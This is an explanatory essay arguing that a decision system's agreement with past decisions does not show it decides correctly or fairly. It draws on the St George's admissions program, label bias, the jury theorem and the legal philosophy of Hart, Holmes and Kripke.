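# Agreement with past decisions and fairness: why a system that matches its training data may still decide wrongly

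## What does it mean for a decision system to match past decisions?

Courts, benefit offices, banks and universities decide many similar cases and keep records of their decisions. A decision system trained on past cases is a computer program that finds patterns in such records and uses those patterns to decide new cases or to advise the person who decides. Developers usually judge the program by its agreement with the records, meaning the share of cases in which its output matches the recorded decision. It is easier to see what that share measures in an old, simple program than in a modern one.

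### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and made offers to about 70% of those, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. The school therefore rejected most applicants at the first stage, when staff read the written forms.

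Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of those readers, wrote a program to do the reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies in the way his colleagues chose. He watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program until its results resembled theirs. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that he achieved this resemblance by giving negative weights to being female and to being "non-Caucasian". The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

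In 1979 the school had both the program and the human assessors assess the same applicants. Lowry and Macpherson report that the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

IEEE Spectrum describes that figure as the program agreeing with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time, which is slightly different from correlation. Both measure closeness to the panel, but correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A program that marked every applicant ten points lower than the panel did would correlate with it perfectly but, with the same pass mark, would select fewer people for interview.

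Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the weights by accident in November 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), he describes walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications, and asking him to enter one applicant in two ways. The applicant scored 19 as a male Caucasian and 37 as a female non-Caucasian. Low scores were better, so the first version would have been interviewed and the second rejected. IEEE Spectrum puts the penalties at 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, which add up to the 18-point gap Collier saw, although the magazine describes them as points taken off, as if high scores were better.

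Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated breaches of Britain's race discrimination law. In *Medical school admissions* (1988), the Commission found the school guilty of unlawful discrimination. It wrote that the program had "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius). The school accepted the finding and revised its procedures, a minister told Parliament that month (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988).

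According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year (about 3%) may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports the finding more narrowly, as up to 60 non-Caucasian candidates in one year. The 1979 trial would probably not have counted these rejections as mistakes, since it treated a rejection as correct if the selectors would have made it too.

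Before Collier, some staff noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the reviewing committee that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect. The rules do seem to have come from that data, but this did not address the worry, which was whether the school should be applying them.

The bias was also hard to see from the make-up of the student body. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many non-Caucasian students had bypassed the program by entering through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill places left over after exam results. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11% of its Caucasian entrants.

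### Learning from labelled cases

Franglen set his weights by hand. Supervised learning, the technique behind most current systems of this kind, sets weights automatically, but the task is the same.

The learning procedure starts from a collection of past cases, each of which might be an applicant, a claimant or a defendant. Each case has features, the recorded facts that the computer may use (exam grades, age, the text of a letter), and a label, the recorded answer for that case, such as "interview" or "reject". The cases used for learning form the training set. The procedure takes a formula with adjustable weights, computes an output for every training case, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts the weights a little to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this until further shifts no longer reduce the mismatch. The finished formula is the model.

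*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses the example of a spam filter. People label many e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which characteristics, such as certain phrases or senders, are associated with each label. The procedure works the same way whether or not the labels are sensible. If the same people had labelled every newsletter as spam, the filter would have learned to remove newsletters, and it would have scored well when measured by agreement with their labels.

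A model with enough weights can memorise its training cases, so developers test it on a held-out set of labelled cases that played no part in the learning. If Y is the recorded decision in a case and Ŷ is the model's output, accuracy is the fraction of test cases in which Ŷ = Y. The double-marking at St George's in 1979 resembled a held-out test, but Lowry and Macpherson write that the program "was modified until" it reached the 90–95% figure. If Franglen was still adjusting it against the applicants he tested it on, the figure overstated the program's likely performance on the next year's applicants.

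Accuracy combines two kinds of mismatch. A false positive is a case in which the model outputs "yes" and the record has "no", and a false negative is the reverse. The difference can matter a lot when one answer is rare. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017), a computer science paper, describes a more recent program similar to Franglen's, a classifier trained on three years of applications to a graduate programme to model the graduate chair's admission decisions. Its developers included sex and country of origin among the features, partly to check whether the classifier would pick up biased decisions. For master's applicants, its accuracy on the test data was 89.2%. Its precision, the share of its "admit" outputs that the chair had also admitted, was 13.1%. Its recall, the share of the chair's admissions that it found, was 55.3%. For 2,000 applicants, these percentages imply roughly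 the following counts.

| | Classifier: admit | Classifier: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Chair admitted | 29 | 23 (false negatives) |
| Chair rejected | 193 (false positives) | 1,755 |

The chair admitted only about 52 people in 2,000. A program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the chair in about 97% of cases, making it more accurate than the classifier.

"False" in these terms also means disagreeing with the record. If the St George's panel had turned down a strong applicant because of a foreign surname and the program had let that applicant through, the test would have scored this as a false positive.

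Computer scientists often call the label the "ground truth", which makes it sound more certain than it is. Dix's textbook glossary entry, *ground truth*, defines it as the correct output for a training case and adds that it may come from people labelling the data by hand. Standards bodies define the term more cautiously. AKIT's *ground truth*, an entry in an Estonian technical glossary, reproduces one international definition under which ground truth consists of annotations "that are taken to be correct". It also reproduces the definition in the AI vocabulary of ISO/IEC (2022), with a note that the term does not imply that the labels consistently match the real values. Earth scientists use the same phrase for readings that check a satellite's instruments. *Ground Truth*, from CEOS, the international committee of satellite agencies, describes such a reading as another measurement, not necessarily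 one closer to the true value.

So "ground truth" is whatever the developers have agreed to compare outputs with. For a system trained on decisions, "95% accurate" means that it agreed with the recorded decision in 95 out of 100 test cases. Much of the work on fairness follows the same convention. Popular fairness measures compare a model's decisions or errors across groups. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) at Facebook point out in *Fairness On The Ground* that these measures rely on the labels being ground truth, and that this is not always so.

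### Earlier decisions and later events

*Getting Fairness Right* (Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki, 2020) separates labels that state indisputable facts, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, from labels that record what people decided in the past. Those decisions may carry the bias of the people who made them, which is called label bias when it falls more heavily on one group. The kind of label determines whether the model learns to predict a fact or a human decision.

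Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give an example of each. Their spam model predicts human judgment, since it outputs the chance that a person like the earlier labellers would label a message as spam. Their loan model predicts behaviour, since it outputs the chance that a borrower with certain characteristics will fail to repay.

A model for bail cases can be trained on either past decisions or their outcomes. A judge must either detain a defendant or release them until trial. If a developer uses the decisions in a court's files as labels, the model predicts whether those judges would have detained a given person. If the developer instead uses records of whether released defendants turned up in court, the model predicts whether a person would fail to appear if released.

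An event label, such as whether a defendant turned up in court, lets us check a model against what happened instead of against another person's opinion. But to turn the model's forecast into a decision, somebody still has to settle how high a risk of non-appearance justifies locking a person up, and the data don't contain that threshold. Somebody also has to choose the event. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, imagines a company that wants to find good employees and must first define "good", perhaps as selling the most or never being late. If poorer staff live further out and have worse journeys, choosing punctuality puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the rest of the job better. The recorded event can also be a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for what matters, as rearrest is for reoffending.

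At St George's, the label was a decision, the panel's grading. The school could have collected an event label, such as "qualified as a doctor", only for applicants it had admitted. No one tested whether Franglen's program picked people who went on to practise medicine well.

### Matching, being right and being fair

Someone who recommends a decision system may be making any of three claims about it. The first is that it matches the record, meaning that its outputs equal the recorded decisions (Ŷ = Y). The second is that it gives the right answer, Y*, which is the decision that the governing law or moral standard supports, whatever anyone decided before (Ŷ = Y*). The third is that it treats people fairly, which concerns both how it handles a person and how it handles that person compared with others.

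An invented example shows that matching past decisions, reaching the right answer and treating people fairly are different things. A statute grants a mobility benefit to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres unaided. For years officials have refused every claimant whose evidence came from a physiotherapist instead of a doctor, although the statute contains no such rule. A woman who cannot walk 50 metres now applies with a physiotherapist's letter. Program A refuses her, as the officials would have done, so it matches the record but gets the answer wrong. Program B grants her claim because of her postcode, and would refuse her equally immobile cousin who lives in a different one. Its answer in her case is right, but it treats people unfairly. Program C applies the 50-metre test to every claimant, whoever signed the letter. It is fair, at least in treating like claimants alike, but it departs from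 the record when it grants a claim supported by a physiotherapist's evidence.

Program C's fairness is more debatable than the example suggests. Claimants refused last year on identical evidence might ask why this woman should do better than they did. People can also object to how a system treated them even when they accept the result. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, opens with a student who is proud of her creative essay and gets a perfect score, but is disappointed to learn that a computer graded it. The chapter also describes a defendant who fully intends to appear in court, but whom a program rates as likely to miss it because of how other people like him behaved.

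A held-out test gives direct evidence of whether a system matches the record. Whether it also gives evidence that the system decides correctly and treats people fairly matters most in adjudication, which means deciding a particular person's claim or dispute by applying a general standard to the facts. Courts, tribunals and benefit offices hold large files of earlier decisions but seldom have a separate list of the right ones, so a developer has Y but usually not Y*. If a system agrees with 95 of every 100 decisions in such a file, how much does that show about whether its decisions are right and whether it treats people fairly?

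## Why does a record of past decisions not settle what is right?

Suppose a benefit office tests its program on old cases and finds that it agrees with the officials in 95 of every 100. Someone who concludes that the program decides correctly is relying on an argument with three steps:

1. The program's decisions match the officials' recorded decisions.
2. The officials' recorded decisions were right.
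3. Therefore the program's decisions are right.

The test supports step 1 but not step 2, which people tend to leave unstated. The conclusion doesn't follow without step 2.

Step 2 can be useful even if it is only roughly true. If the officials were right in 90 cases out of 100 and the program matches them in 95, then, for yes-or-no decisions, the program is right in 85 to 95 cases. It is right in 95 if all five of its disagreements correct an official's mistake, and in 85 if all five replace a correct decision with a wrong one. If the officials were right in only 60 cases, the same 95% agreement would mean the program is right in 55 to 65. A developer who has only the record can't tell whether the officials were right in 90 cases or in 60.

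Even if every past decision was correct, a program that matches them all may still decide new cases wrongly. Take again the statute that grants a benefit to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres unaided, and suppose this time that every past claimant with a physiotherapist's letter could walk that far, so the officials were right to refuse them. A program could match these decisions by refusing anyone who sends a physiotherapist's letter. But the refusals were correct because the claimants could walk 50 metres, not because they sent a letter, so the program would wrongly refuse the first claimant who sends one and cannot walk that far.

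### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described the general form of the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He writes that in every system of morality he has met, the author starts with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly moves to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation". He says an author who uses "ought" should explain how it can follow from statements that do not contain it, an inference that seems to him "altogether inconceivable".

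The fact that officials refused 400 claimants who had physiotherapists' letters does not by itself show that an official ought to refuse the next one. Another 4,000 refusals would not show it either, because they would also only be facts about what officials did. The conclusion needs a premise about what officials ought to do, such as "officials ought to go on deciding as they have decided". Lawyers who defend precedent accept some version of that premise, but they have to argue for it.

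The philosopher Austin Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to AI systems that learn values from records of human choices. A person may choose one option over another out of deep ethical commitment, whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding of the options, and the data look the same in every case. An official's refusal might likewise come from a careful reading of the statute, office habit, pressure to keep spending down or a rushed afternoon, and the label is "refuse" in each case.

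Spizzirri considers the objection that developers could assume a moral framework at the start and use the data only to fill in its details. He answers that this only moves the gap, since choosing the framework is itself a moral commitment. That seems right, but it is less damaging in adjudication than in the cases he has in mind. A developer who starts from the 50-metre test is using a framework the legislature supplied, and uses past decisions only to help show how the test applies to particular people.

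Some philosophers think the gap between "is" and "ought" is narrower than Hume supposed. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", it follows, given a few ordinary facts, that Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that this follows only for people who accept the practice of promising, and that their acceptance introduces the "ought". Law may work in the way Searle described. If a legislature passed the mobility statute, perhaps it follows that officials legally ought to pay people who cannot walk 50 metres. But that argument relies on the statute being law. How officials later decided cases is a different fact, and it supports a legal "ought" only if the legal system gives past decisions that role.

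### Which rule did the past decisions follow?

Even if we decided to go on as before, we would need to know what going on as before means. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that the word "plus", as you have always used it, meant a different operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

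x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you had meant quus all along, you should now answer 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer. Your past answers can't be that fact, because they would be the same whether you meant addition or quus.

Kripke argues that being disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 does not make that answer right, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a woman regularly forgets to carry when she adds long columns. If her dispositions settled what she means by "plus", she would not be adding badly but performing some other operation correctly. Kripke calls the relation between what people mean and what they go on to do "normative, not descriptive". A description of her dispositions can therefore predict her answers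 without establishing which ones are correct.

Both halves of the argument apply to a model fitted to judges' behaviour. Any finite set of decisions fits many rules. In the office where every claimant with a physiotherapist's letter could walk, "refuse people who can walk 50 metres" and "refuse people with physiotherapists' letters" give the same results in every past case, but opposite results for the first claimant who has such a letter and cannot walk. Training produces one of these rules or a mixture of them. The result depends on the available features, the form of the model and the training method, none of which is a legal reason.

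Human learners face the same uncertainty. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy might wonder whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. Hart says the boy works out what to copy from common sense and from what he knows about the purposes adults think important. A model that has only the case files lacks that background. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of other text about statutes and their purposes, which may steer it towards the sensible rule. But if a developer then trains it to match the files, a silly rule that matches them better will score higher.

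Kripke's argument about mistakes bears even more directly on what an agreement score can show. A model can smooth over an isolated mistake, such as one made on an official's bad day, because it doesn't fit the surrounding pattern. A consistent mistake is part of the pattern, so the model can't smooth it over, and a held-out test counts it as correct. The test checks only outputs. Grant and Wischik (2020) remark in *Getting Past Logic*, a chapter comparing machine learning with the history of legal thought, that this kind of testing would work just as well on "a flock of dyspeptic parrots".

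Kripke's critics have a good but limited answer to the point about mistakes. They say that what matters is how a person would answer in ideal conditions, with enough time and attention and no confusion. Kripke doubts that anyone can specify those conditions without assuming which answers are right. In law, though, people use this idea comfortably, and the right decision might be the one that a careful, informed and impartial judge would reach. If so, the record may differ from that standard, because it contains the decisions of real judges, most of whom work in worse conditions.

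The argument also applies to people. If past applications never fix a rule by themselves, they don't fix one for a judge who learned law from cases either. The practical difference between the judge and a model is that we can ask the judge what the rule is for, and object if the answer is bad.

### Predicting a court and deciding a case

One famous theory of law would make step 2 unnecessary. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and "nothing more pretentious". If that is what law is, then a program's accurate predictions of court decisions are statements of the law, and we don't need a further argument that the courts were right.

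Holmes explains the idea through a "bad man", who cares nothing for his neighbours' morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man wants to know what the judges will do to him, not how lawyers derive a rule from first principles. Holmes therefore treats a legal duty as a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or failing to do certain things. He uses the same test to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. A lawyer doesn't mention that a client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the lawyer foresees that the court will act the same way regardless.

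The hat example shows why the theory fits a trained model well but does not justify using one. If a town's judges treated people in white hats more harshly, a lawyer there would have to mention the hat, and a model trained on the town's cases would give it a weight. At St George's, a foreign surname counted against applicants in the same way. Someone advising an applicant in 1982 would have been right to consider the surname when estimating the applicant's chances, but the school was wrong to consider it when making its decision.

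Hart replies to prediction theories in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He argues that where people have a rule, breaking it is the reason for punishment as well as a sign that punishment will probably follow. His simpler objection is that if having a duty to report for military service just meant being likely to suffer for staying at home, it would be contradictory to say that a man had the duty but was perfectly safe because he had bribed the court. People say such things without contradiction. Hart grants that duty and likely punishment usually go together in a working legal system, but in a particular case one can exist without the other.

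The difficulty is worst for judges, because a judge who asks what the law requires can hardly be asking for a forecast of their own ruling. *Legal realism*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, remarks that judging would be very strange if it worked that way. The notes also record a student's suggestion that the judge might be forecasting what a higher court will do. That works for lower courts, and some judges surely do think this way when they worry about appeals, but the highest court has no higher court to forecast.

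Hart instead proposes that judges take what he calls the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains this as the practical attitude of accepting a rule: a person who has it follows the rule, criticises others for breaking it and regards the criticism as legitimate. The attitude need not be a moral one, and a judge might apply the law simply to collect a salary. This attitude separates rules from habits. Saying "um" is a habit, for example, and Shapiro observes that hardly anyone thinks they should have said it more often that day.

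A program that replaces the judge is in the same position as the highest court. While people use it for advice on what judges will do, judges are still making rulings for it to predict. Once an office adopts its outputs as the decisions, those rulings stop. The program can still estimate what the old officials would have decided, but unless the office has another reason to think the law requires those decisions, it is only continuing a habit.

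*Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View*, a 2006 essay on the law of civil wrongs, reports that legal philosophers widely credit Hart with demolishing Holmes's account. Holmes is easier to defend if we read him as describing a lawyer's work. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, points out that Holmes makes his abstract claim about law by picturing a lawyer with a client. The client wants to know what will happen, so the lawyer should provide a forecast. Hart's objection about the judge doesn't apply here, because the lawyer is not the one deciding.

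Luban also shows that even someone who only wants to predict court decisions can't ignore right and wrong. A bad man who wants to know when he will have to pay damages must know what conduct counts as negligent. Judges decide that using the ordinary moral sense of "negligence," although Holmes wanted to strip such words of their moral meaning. If courts reason in moral terms, anyone who wants to predict their decisions accurately has to follow that reasoning.

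Some theorists would not be persuaded by this, because they think judges are wrong about what they are doing or ought to stop talking as they do. Green (2014), in *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View*, argues that this is the real disagreement. Hart thought a legal system could not exist unless officials took the internal point of view, whereas on a prediction theory that point of view is unnecessary and statements made from it are morally suspect. Green regards this as an important challenge to Hart's tradition, and describing how judges talk does not answer it. But the challenge is not much help to someone defending a decision program either, because an official who stops talking about what the law requires must still decide whether to grant or refuse a claim.

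In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, the lawyers Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) made a related complaint about machine learning, criticising a 2016 study that used the words of the European Court of Human Rights' judgments to predict whether it had found a violation. They say such work treats a judge as something that turns inputs into outputs, like a storm cloud crossing Lake Ontario, whose path a big enough database may predict better than a meteorologist could. They call this a jurisprudence of behaviorism, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and object that it replaces persuasion with prediction. We can give a judge reasons and demand reasons back, but it makes no sense to do this with a cloud.

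Pasquale and Cashwell's best example concerns cases about private and family life. The group of words that best predicted the outcome in the study included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". If a court used such a model to choose which applications to hear first, they write, it might put sons ahead of daughters or Russians ahead of Poles. The model's forecasts could be accurate for a while if the court happened to have had a run of cases about Russian sons. But using them to decide whom to hear first would be a legal mistake, because being Russian, like wearing the white hat in Holmes's example, has nothing to do with the merits of a claim.

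They also argue that prediction may do harm even if lawyers use it only for advice. If judges are biased against some class of good claims, an accurate model will predict that those claims will fail. Lawyers who rely on it will advise against bringing them, and the people with those claims will lose their chance to persuade anyone. This seems to me their most serious objection, because it applies even when the forecast is accurate.

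Part of their case is that the 2016 method was crude, since it counted words and short phrases without regard to grammar. That part is now dated, because later systems can write what looks like legal argument. McBride, writing after the arrival of GPT-4 in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, replies that text resembling legal reasoning doesn't prove that any reasoning produced it. People will keep disagreeing about that, but the argument against step 2 holds whether or not these systems reason. If developers reward a system for reaching the recorded result, even one that reasons very well will do better by constructing a case for refusing the physiotherapist's patient than by reading the statute correctly.

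### Past decisions as evidence

Past decisions still have value. Judges and officials have training, they see documents and witnesses, and in many systems people can appeal against their mistakes. If most of them are trying to apply the law and are reasonably good at it, their decisions are evidence of what the law requires, just as a doctor's diagnoses are evidence of what is wrong with patients. This argument is consistent with Hume's objection to deducing an "ought" from an "is", because it adds the premise that these people tend to decide correctly.

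Many people's judgments on the same question can be much stronger evidence than any one person's. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785 in what we now call the jury theorem. It applies to a yes-or-no question with a right answer, where each voter has the same chance p of being right and the voters are independent. Independence means that, given the right answer, one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

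If eleven judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when six or more of them are. The chance that exactly k judges are right is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven, multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, where p is each judge's chance of being right. There are 462 ways to choose six judges, so the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁵, or about 13.2%. The table shows the total chance for six to eleven judges, both for judges who are right 70% of the time and for judges who are right only 40% of the time.

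| Judges who are right | Chance if each is right 70% of the time | Chance if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.2% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 22.0% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 25.7% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| Majority right | about 92% | about 25% |

A majority vote of eleven judges is therefore more reliable than a single judge's decision if each judge is fairly good, but less reliable if each does slightly worse than a coin toss.

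A model trained on many officials' decisions in similar cases tends to output the most common answer, much like a majority vote, so it can be right more often than the officials it learned from. Suppose a model gives the majority answer of our eleven judges, who are each right 70% of the time, and we test it against a twelfth judge of the same quality. The model is right 92% of the time. It agrees with the twelfth judge when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in about 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.3, or 67%, of cases. The agreement rate here greatly understates the model's accuracy.

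Suppose instead that all the judges are right only 30% of the time. The majority is right in about 8% of cases, and the model's agreement with a twelfth judge is 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.92 × 0.7, which is 67% again. An agreement test gives the same result for a model that is nearly always right and a model that is nearly always wrong. To tell which model we have, we need a reason from outside the record to think the judges were better than chance.

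The theorem also requires the judges' mistakes to be independent, and this is its most fragile assumption. If all eleven judges follow the same handbook, the majority is no more accurate than one judge, at 70%. A shared prejudice that affects only some cases is harder to see. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time in three-quarters of cases, but only 40% of the time in the other quarter, where the claimant belongs to a group they all distrust. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4). Even if their votes are independent within each kind of case, the majority is now right about 80% of the time instead of 92%. It is right in 99% of the ordinary cases but only 25% of those involving the distrusted group, where a single judge would be right 40% of the time.

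Adding more judges would not help. With very many judges, the majority would get almost every ordinary case right and almost every case from the distrusted group wrong, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Someone who saw only that number might think the system is fairly good.

I think this reply largely works for routine cases, where officials apply a clear test, have no common reason to lean one way, and face some outside check. In those cases, a match with past decisions is decent evidence of being right. The reply hardly works for people whom officials tended to misjudge in the same way, who are usually the people we are worried about.

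### When practice makes the answer right

The jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer independent of what people decide. Conventionalists deny this for some questions. For example, the left or the right is the correct side of the road only because people have settled on it. If law is like that, then past decisions help make an answer right as well as being evidence of which answer is right.

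Kripke answers his puzzle about "plus" by appealing to agreement within a community. On his reading of Wittgenstein, no fact inside one person's head makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57. We say that someone has mastered addition when her answers agree often enough with ours. But Kripke denies that the right sum is by definition whatever nearly everyone would answer. Agreement allows a community to have a practice of correcting sums, but it doesn't make each popular answer true.

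Hart gives practice a large role in law too. On his view, as Shapiro sets it out, every legal system rests on a rule of recognition, the test its officials use to tell what counts as law. This rule exists only because officials follow and accept it. Other rules can exist without anyone following them, provided they pass the test, so jaywalking may be illegal in a town where everybody does it.

This limits how far conventionalism can support a record of decisions. In the benefit office, official practice makes statutes passed by the legislature law, and the statute gives the benefit to people who can't walk 50 metres. When officials refuse a woman because a physiotherapist signed her letter, they break a rule that their own wider practice makes binding, and doing so for years does not by itself change the statute. Some legal systems do let long practice or earlier rulings change the law, most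 obviously through precedent. But in those systems a legal rule gives the decisions their force, and that rule usually covers the published rulings of higher courts, not every decision an official makes.

Conventionalism has a stronger claim in hard cases. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars and buses, but the people who made it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. In such a case, he argues, the law does not already contain an answer, so the official has to choose between reasonable alternatives. He also thinks there may be no uniquely correct figure when a rule requires a company to charge a "fair rate". Once a court with the authority to choose has done so, its decision can become part of the law, and a model that agrees with it then gets the law right.

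But the same point is a reason not to rely on the pattern when something new comes up. If the toy car required a fresh choice, so will the next thing that nobody foresaw. Hart criticises judges who freeze the meaning of a rule by picking out a few features of the plain cases and applying them to everything afterwards. They gain certainty by "blindly prejudging" cases they know nothing about. A model that extends old decisions to an unfamiliar kind of claim may do much the same.

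A strict legal realist could hold that the law is whatever courts decide, in easy cases as well as hard ones. Hart compares this to a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. The article *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart accepts that judges have discretion and sometimes make law, but denies that this turns adjudication into scorer's discretion.

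The realist view would make step 2 true by definition, since courts could never be wrong about the law. It would also make step 3 almost empty. If "right" just means "what the courts decided", then telling a claimant that the program's decisions are right only tells her that they match the courts' decisions. She could still ask whether those decisions were just, and Holmes would not have objected. In the same address in which he defined law as prophecy, he said that no one would deny that wrong statutes "can be and are enforced".

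## Does fairness require deciding as before?

Officials who have for years wrongly refused claimants with physiotherapists' letters might argue that granting the next such claim would be unfair to everyone they turned away on the same evidence. If they are right, a program that matches their past decisions has some moral value even where those decisions were wrong, because it treats new claimants the same way the office treated earlier ones.

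Their defence relies on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. Lawyers usually credit it to Aristotle, but Peters thinks this is misleading (*Foolish Consistency*, 1996). Aristotle was discussing how to share goods in proportion to merit, and he thought it unjust for equals to receive unequal shares or for unequals to receive equal ones. Equal treatment follows from giving people what they merit, so a refusal that a past claimant didn't merit is no reason to refuse anyone else.

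Hart kept the principle but divided it in two. Thomsen (2018), in *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, quotes him as saying that justice combines the constant precept "Treat like cases alike" with "a shifting or varying criterion" for deciding which cases are alike. The officials have supplied only the precept. The new claimant has a physiotherapist's letter, like the people they refused, but she also cannot walk 50 metres, like the people they paid. The officials need some reason to prefer the first comparison.

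### Is the principle empty?

Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the precept of treating like cases alike has no content until some outside standard determines who is alike, and that once we have that standard we no longer need the precept. Kenneth Winston had criticised the precept in 1974, and Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, counts both men among the many scholars who have exposed its near emptiness.

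Peters explains Westen's point with a law that lets people practise as lawyers if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. Two candidates may share a height or a birthday, but under this law only their exam results determine whether they are alike. "Alike" therefore means "equally entitled under the exam rule", and the precept that like people should be treated alike becomes "people who are equally entitled to practise are equally entitled to practise". That is true, but the exam rule already settled who may practise.

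Thomsen shows that we need the outside standard to judge whether a difference in treatment is fair. Suppose a court gives people with some property P prison sentences 25% longer than everyone else's. If P is having planned the crime in advance, the court may be treating unlike cases differently, as it should. But if P is having certain parents, the court is discriminating, even though the sentencing figures could be identical. Thomsen concludes that two cases are alike when the same decisions would be permissible in both. On that definition, an office can't tell which old cases resemble a new one until it knows what the right answers were.

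Erwin Chemerinsky replied to Westen with examples in which inequality itself seems to be the wrong. In one, from an 1886 Supreme Court case, San Francisco refused laundry permits to every Chinese applicant and granted them to 79 of 80 white applicants. Peters answers that the wrong lies in refusing people a permit for being Chinese. That explains why the refusals were unjust, but comparing the two groups was still useful because it revealed the city's reason. Someone who saw only the Chinese applicants' files might have thought the city refused them because of the condition of their laundries.

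Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, reject the charge of emptiness for a different reason. They formalize the maxim and find that it determines the outcome of far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most legal theorists would find untenable, so it doesn't help the officials much on this reading either.

### Repeating a mistake

The officials need a stronger principle than the one Westen attacked. Their refusal of one person must count as a reason to refuse a similar person, even if the first refusal was wrong. Lyons (1985), in *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent*, examined whether treating like cases alike requires following every precedent, however regrettable. He read the like-cases principle first as a purely formal rule and then as a demand for moral consistency, and found that neither reading supports the argument. Moral consistency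 rules out applying a standard to one person and exempting another for no reason. But an official who comes to think the old standard was wrong, and applies a better one to everybody from then on, isn't doing that. Lyons left open whether courts might have other good reasons to follow precedent.

Peters goes further and argues that repeating an unjust decision adds injustice. In his example, a judge wrongly allows a woman to pursue a new kind of injury claim because he finds her attractive. A man then brings an identical claim, and a second judge dismisses it, as the law requires. Many people will feel that the man was treated unfairly. Peters thinks they are really reacting to the favour shown to the woman, or to the harm that inconsistent rulings do to public trust and to people's plans.

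If the second judge lets the man's claim proceed for the sake of equality, the man's result depends partly on the woman's looks, which caused the ruling that the judge is copying. It also depends on luck, since nobody would have objected to dismissing his claim if he had reached the court first. Peters adds that the judge would not be treating the man equally with everyone who ever received justice. This argument is weaker, because a defender of equality can reasonably limit the comparison to people who bring the same claim.

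The argument about causes matters most for trained systems. Franglen fitted his program to the selectors' gradings, so an applicant to St George's in 1982 could lose a place because of prejudice that selectors had shown years earlier when grading other applicants.

Peters accepts that an old decision can matter through its effects, just as a lightning strike matters to how we should treat the person it hits. If people have signed contracts in reliance on a ruling, upsetting their plans may be unjust even if the ruling was wrong. But it is hard to imagine a disabled claimant arranging her life in reliance on being refused. The people refused last year do have a complaint, and the remedy is to reopen their cases. Peters quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that "No mans error becomes his own Law", meaning that a judge who has ruled wrongly is not bound to rule the same way again.

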